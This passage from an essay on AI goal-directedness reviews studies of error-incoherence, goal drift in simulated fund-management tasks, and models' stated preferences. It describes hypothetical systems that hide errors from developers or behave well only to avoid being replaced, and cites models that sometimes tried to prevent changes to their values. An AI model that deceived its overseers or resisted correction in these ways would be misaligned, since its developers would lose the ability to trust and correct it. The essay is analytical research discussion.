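The main reply to their essay is that developers could create long-term goals by accident while asking only for short-term work. Suppose a company trains a system to write software and scores each program on how well it seems to run in the first hour. The system learns to hide error reports. The company finds out three weeks later and penalises it. The system might learn not to hide errors, or it might learn to hide them only in ways the company won't discover within three weeks. In the second case, the company has lengthened the system's horizon.

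The same thing could happen through selection. Suppose 95 of 100 systems have short-term goals and cheat whenever it raises their immediate score. The other five have long-term goals and behave well for now to avoid being replaced. If the company removes every system it catches cheating, it may be left with those five.

One answer is that a company that uses a cheating system would suffer much of the harm itself, so it would have a reason to find the cause. That would help if the company could spare the time and money to find it. But if retraining the system removed the visible problem in an afternoon, a company with competitors might not look any further.

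Some of Barak and Edelman's premises about AI are out of date. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and they doubted it would work well over long horizons. AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could then.

This makes it harder to argue that a lack of feedback will keep AI systems from doing long tasks. It doesn't refute the claim about strategy, because people can usually check a program when it is finished, but may have to wait years to judge a company's strategy.

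### Long tasks without long-term goals

A system that can finish long tasks must be persistent in some sense. If it started pursuing something else every time it met an obstacle, it would rarely finish anything difficult. Some people in AI alignment therefore argue that a system that is good at long tasks will behave as though it wants things, and that these may not be the things its developers intended.

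But a system needs to keep its target only until the task is done, and that target doesn't have to be a final goal. A builder might deal with a year of bad weather and late deliveries to finish a house, then never think about it again, because her final goal was her pay, which she received every month.

Carlsmith describes how a system with only short-term goals could help someone achieve a long-term goal that she couldn't achieve by herself. Suppose Ana wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. She has no idea how, but she can recognise a good next step. An AI system suggests the steps, and its only goal is for her to approve of the latest one. As long as she approves only of suggestions that help, it has a reason to give her a good long-term plan.

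Ana supplies V, the estimate of everything that will follow from each step, in the notation used earlier for someone who looks one step ahead. If her estimate is poor, the system will suggest steps that look good but don't work. Even then, it would have no reason of its own to seek power next year.

This arrangement might not last. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check even one step at a time, and developers may not be able to control which goals a system acquires. Someone could turn a capable short-term system into a long-term one fairly easily. Companies will probably want systems that aim directly at outcomes such as next year's profit, and may not want to approve every step. Even ordinary safety training involves outcomes far in the future, since developers want a system to refuse to help with a bomb even if it won't go off for ten years.

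### How much people can tell us about machines

Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean agent, we could replace one goal with another and the rest of the agent would immediately start working towards the new one. In a messy agent, goals, skills, beliefs and habits are too entangled for this. He suspects people are somewhere in between. They can often work out how to do an unfamiliar task, which takes flexible reasoning about means and ends. But they may also take a biscuit as they pass the jar without having decided to, or be honest without calculating whether honesty serves their goals.

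Greater capability could make an agent rely more on explicit reasoning towards a goal or more on habit, depending on its work. Explicit reasoning is more useful when the work keeps changing, and habit when the agent must decide quickly in a familiar setting. For example, an experienced bond trader may do better by instinct than a newcomer who reasons through every trade.

People therefore show that an agent can have a wide range of abilities without a single fixed goal directing them, but not that most ways of building a capable agent would produce one like this. All people have similar brains, grow up among other people and have little power to rewrite themselves, so they are closer to one example than to eight billion independent ones. Human behaviour also gives us little reason to think that an agent with changeable goals would be harmless, since people whose goals change still compete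 for money and power.

How far the human example applies to a machine also depends on how the machine gets its abilities. Byrnes thinks language models get theirs mainly from imitating people, so they might also pick up a human willingness to change their goals. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without imitating people. Developers often combine the two methods, first training a model on human writing and then rewarding it for doing well at tasks. The longer they continue the second stage, the less we can infer about the model's goals from what we know about people.

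## How consistently do AI systems pursue goals?

If more capable agents tend to settle on fixed goals, we might expect smarter things to behave more consistently. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suspected the opposite and ran a small survey. He recruited 14 volunteers who had a PhD or were studying for one, and who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both:

1. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations, 60 entities in all.
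2. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence.
3. Six ranked them by coherence. Nobody ranked both, though one person must have done two of the other jobs.

One set of raters judged how smart living things, organisations and AI models seemed, and another judged how coherent they seemed. In all three groups, the entities rated smarter tended to be rated less coherent. AI models also seemed far less coherent than living things of similar intelligence.

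The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein had explained coherence to them in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well its behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far it was from being a "hot mess" that undermines itself. An entity can be coherent in one of these senses but not in another. Ana has no obvious single goal, but if her job, her child and her savings plan fit together, she isn't undermining herself the way someone does who keeps making and dropping the same resolution. Sohl-Dickstein, who called the survey a pilot, also noted that people may just find it harder to see what a clever creature is trying to do.

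Even if the pattern is real, a less coherent entity could still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested estimating effectiveness by multiplying an entity's ability by the share of it used coherently. An entity with an ability of 10 that uses 80% of it coherently would score 8, while one with an ability of 100 that uses 30% coherently would score 30.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other:

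error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a model writes a program that has to pass ten automatic tests. If it fails the same two tests every time, all its error is bias, and its incoherence is 0%. If it instead has a 20% chance of failing each test on each attempt, its error is still 0.2, but 0.04 of that is squared bias and 0.16 is variance, so its incoherence is 80%.

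Because incoherence is a share, a better model can have more of it:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |
| Model B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 50% |

Model A makes much less error and its results vary less, but it counts as more incoherent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, though not every model on every task. The tasks included hard science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface.

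On all these tasks, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, because models reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question or repair. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced incoherence, because averaging lowers variance but not bias. If Model A averaged three answers, its variance would fall from 0.03 to 0.01 and its incoherence from 75% to 50%. An agent that has already sent an email or sold some shares can't average its attempts this way.

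The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In the bowl experiment, larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that their aim at the lowest point improved faster than their reliability in moving towards it.

Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AI systems pursuing goals nobody trained them to pursue. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

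### What the critics said

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary one. Under that definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. A very capable system with tiny errors could be rated highly incoherent, which would tell us little about whether it was pursuing a dangerous goal. The post also argues that the paper overemphasised cases where larger models were more incoherent. In another family of models, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

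Bias can come from limited ability as well as from a wrong goal. In the bowl experiment, a small model that stops short of the lowest point may be unable to get there. Variation isn't always a fault, as one reader pointed out. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random is harder to exploit than one who always plays rock.

Another reader defended the paper by arguing that a competent system with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same direction, because it can identify which actions serve that goal. Mostly random errors are therefore some evidence that a system isn't competently pursuing a wrong goal. But they are evidence only if the task gives the system a chance to act on its goal. If Ana secretly wanted to leave nursing, we wouldn't learn this from her mistakes in an anatomy exam. A system could also behave well during tests to hide its goal.

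One of the paper's authors replied that the post was partly right. The author said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

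Another critique of comparing long and short attempts is that, for some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the four answers, while a long argument could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. Someone deciding whether to trust a long answer might not care why long answers vary, but the reason matters for predicting how other models will fail.

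A third critic thinks the measure combines several kinds of failure. A model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have everything it needs and still act badly. To identify the first kind, researchers could repeat the instruction just before the model acts and see whether the error disappears. The critic predicts that it often would. Similarly, Ana can forget to move money into her deposit account and still want the house.

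### Staying with an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested more directly whether language models keep to a goal. They made a model the manager of a simulated investment fund and told it, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It could buy and sell shares over many rounds. Meanwhile, it received emails from unhappy investors and news of more profitable rivals, but none of these messages told it to change its goal.

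The researchers measured *goal drift* by comparing the model's trades with those it made without this pressure. If it put 80% of its available money into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. They tested four models:

- *With a simple instruction to maximise profit,* all four drifted when the messages favoured low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6.
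- *With a simple instruction to minimise emissions,* scores were lower, between 0.25 and 0.37.
- *With a more forceful instruction* that this was the model's "one and only goal", drift was much lower for every model and either goal.

In a harder test, the model's final goal was low emissions, but it first had to make profits to achieve that goal. The model was supposed to notice when the fund reached a certain size, then sell its high-emission shares and return to the original goal.

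All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its new investments in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly by keeping old shares, even after 64 rounds. But it had been among the worst when it had only a simple instruction to maximise profit, so a single score for how well each model sticks to goals would be misleading.

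Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right shares without pressure to do otherwise, but often failed to sell the wrong ones. A model that ended with 45% of its portfolio in high-emission shares after the profit phase, but would have ended with 5% without that phase, would score 0.4 for inaction however well it invested new money.

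Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift by replacing the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the amount of text the models had read since their instructions was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the models' own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. The models seemed to be continuing their earlier pattern of behaviour. The researchers regard this explanation as suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

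### Drift in newer models

By 2026 this test had become easy for newer models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximise profit and put them under pressure for 30 rounds. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then tried other ways to make the newer models drift:

| Test | Kept to the assigned goal | Often did not |
|---|---|---|
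| Taking over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning |
| New instructions to minimise emissions, after pursuing profit | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning |
| A user's message that contradicts the original instructions | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning |

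Some models that took over a fund seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. When the goal changed partway through one version of the takeover test, models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares they had inherited. Unclear instructions can also be part of the problem. GPT-5 mini drifted from the goal when its instructions didn't state that the budget included shares the fund already held, but kept to it when they did.

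These tests measure whether a model follows its current instructions, which is close to the opposite of having a goal that lasts regardless of instructions. In the second test in the table, a model passes if it switches at once when its instructions change. If it keeps pursuing profit, the researchers count that as a failure, even though its goal has stayed the same. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that resist drift could also be more dangerous, because they might be harder to correct.

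They also ran a simulated emergency room, where the agent was assigned to put insured patients first but was pressured to treat the sickest. An agent that drifted towards treating the sickest would be doing what most people would probably want. The effect of taking over from a drifting model differed greatly between the emergency room and the investment fund.

It can also be hard to tell goal drift from sensible adaptation, as when Ana gives up on buying a house and looks for a long lease. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still have no general criterion for whether a system has kept its goal or drifted from it, and the measures researchers have proposed are early and not standardised.

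### Consistent preferences

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers without giving it a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one.

They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. Because a model may choose differently when asked again, they gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

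P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted such functions better. They were also less often circular in the way that Ana's preferences about the flat and the two houses were. The largest models' preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

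Newer models look similar. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings of religions, animals, countries and policies to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them.

Making a model choose between two options can hide that it has no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models said the options were equal or that it depended between 48% and 100% of the time when questions about their stated preferences allowed those answers. *Utility Engineering*'s first author had replied to a similar objection by saying that the method treats a model that picks each option half the time as indifferent. That handles two equally good options, but "it depends" may mean that the model needs more information or cannot compare them.

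A model's measured preferences also depend on how the question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When a reader reran some of these comparisons and stated explicitly that the people in the option not chosen would die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. Mazeika agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one-to-one. He also reported that a model's preferences stayed very stable at different points in long programming tasks, but changed when researchers asked it to play a different character.

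The same project studied patience by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. Hyperbolic discounting, the pattern behind the detour to the doughnut shop, fitted larger models' answers better than a constant discount rate did. A hyperbolic curve can fall slowly or quickly, so its shape alone doesn't support Mazeika and colleagues' inference that larger models give considerable weight to the future. In the formula 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay in months, a benefit a year away keeps 45% of its value if k is 0.1 but only 8% if k is 1.

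In another test, larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. We would expect this from an agent that protects its goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

All of these are answers to hypothetical questions, so the model's choice has no real consequences. The forum post *Do LLMs have desires* argues that people show what they value by putting effort into getting it, and that a model choosing between two options has no chance to do this. It proposes telling a model that an outcome will happen if it performs well on a task, then checking whether it performs better for outcomes it says it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* follows its preference rankings with behavioural experiments, and its subtitle describes the result as a "utility-behavior gap".

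### Looking for a lasting final goal

These experiments measure repeatable errors, obedience to an assigned goal and consistent stated preferences. A system could do well on any of them without having a lasting final goal, or badly while having one:

| Measure | How a system without a lasting final goal could do well | How a system with one could do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence | It makes the same arithmetic mistake every time | It tries a different route to its goal each time |
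| Goal drift | It follows any instruction until the task ends | Its own goal conflicts with its instructions |
| Consistent preferences | It repeats opinions that were common in its training data | It cares about one thing and is indifferent to nearly everything on the list |

A better test would resemble the one for whether Ana wants the house or her friends' approval. Researchers could look for an outcome that a system brings about in many unrelated tasks without being told to. They could then block its usual route to that outcome and see whether it finds another, or offer it a shortcut and see whether it stops once it has the outcome. If the system brought about the outcome in only one kind of task, a habit from training would be a simpler explanation than a goal.

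Arike and colleagues tested only goals they wrote into the instructions. They recommend studying goals that models acquire in training, and cite experiments by Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. This behaviour is closer to evidence of a final goal, but an attempt in one experiment doesn't show how long the goal would last.

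The meaning of "lasting" is also less clear for a language model than for a person. Psychologists could follow the same Berkeley students from 18 to 40. With a language model, researchers might compare different points in one long conversation, thousands of separate conversations, or successive versions of the model. A model could have stable preferences but a short horizon if its preferences were the same in every conversation but none of them concerned what happens after that conversation ends.
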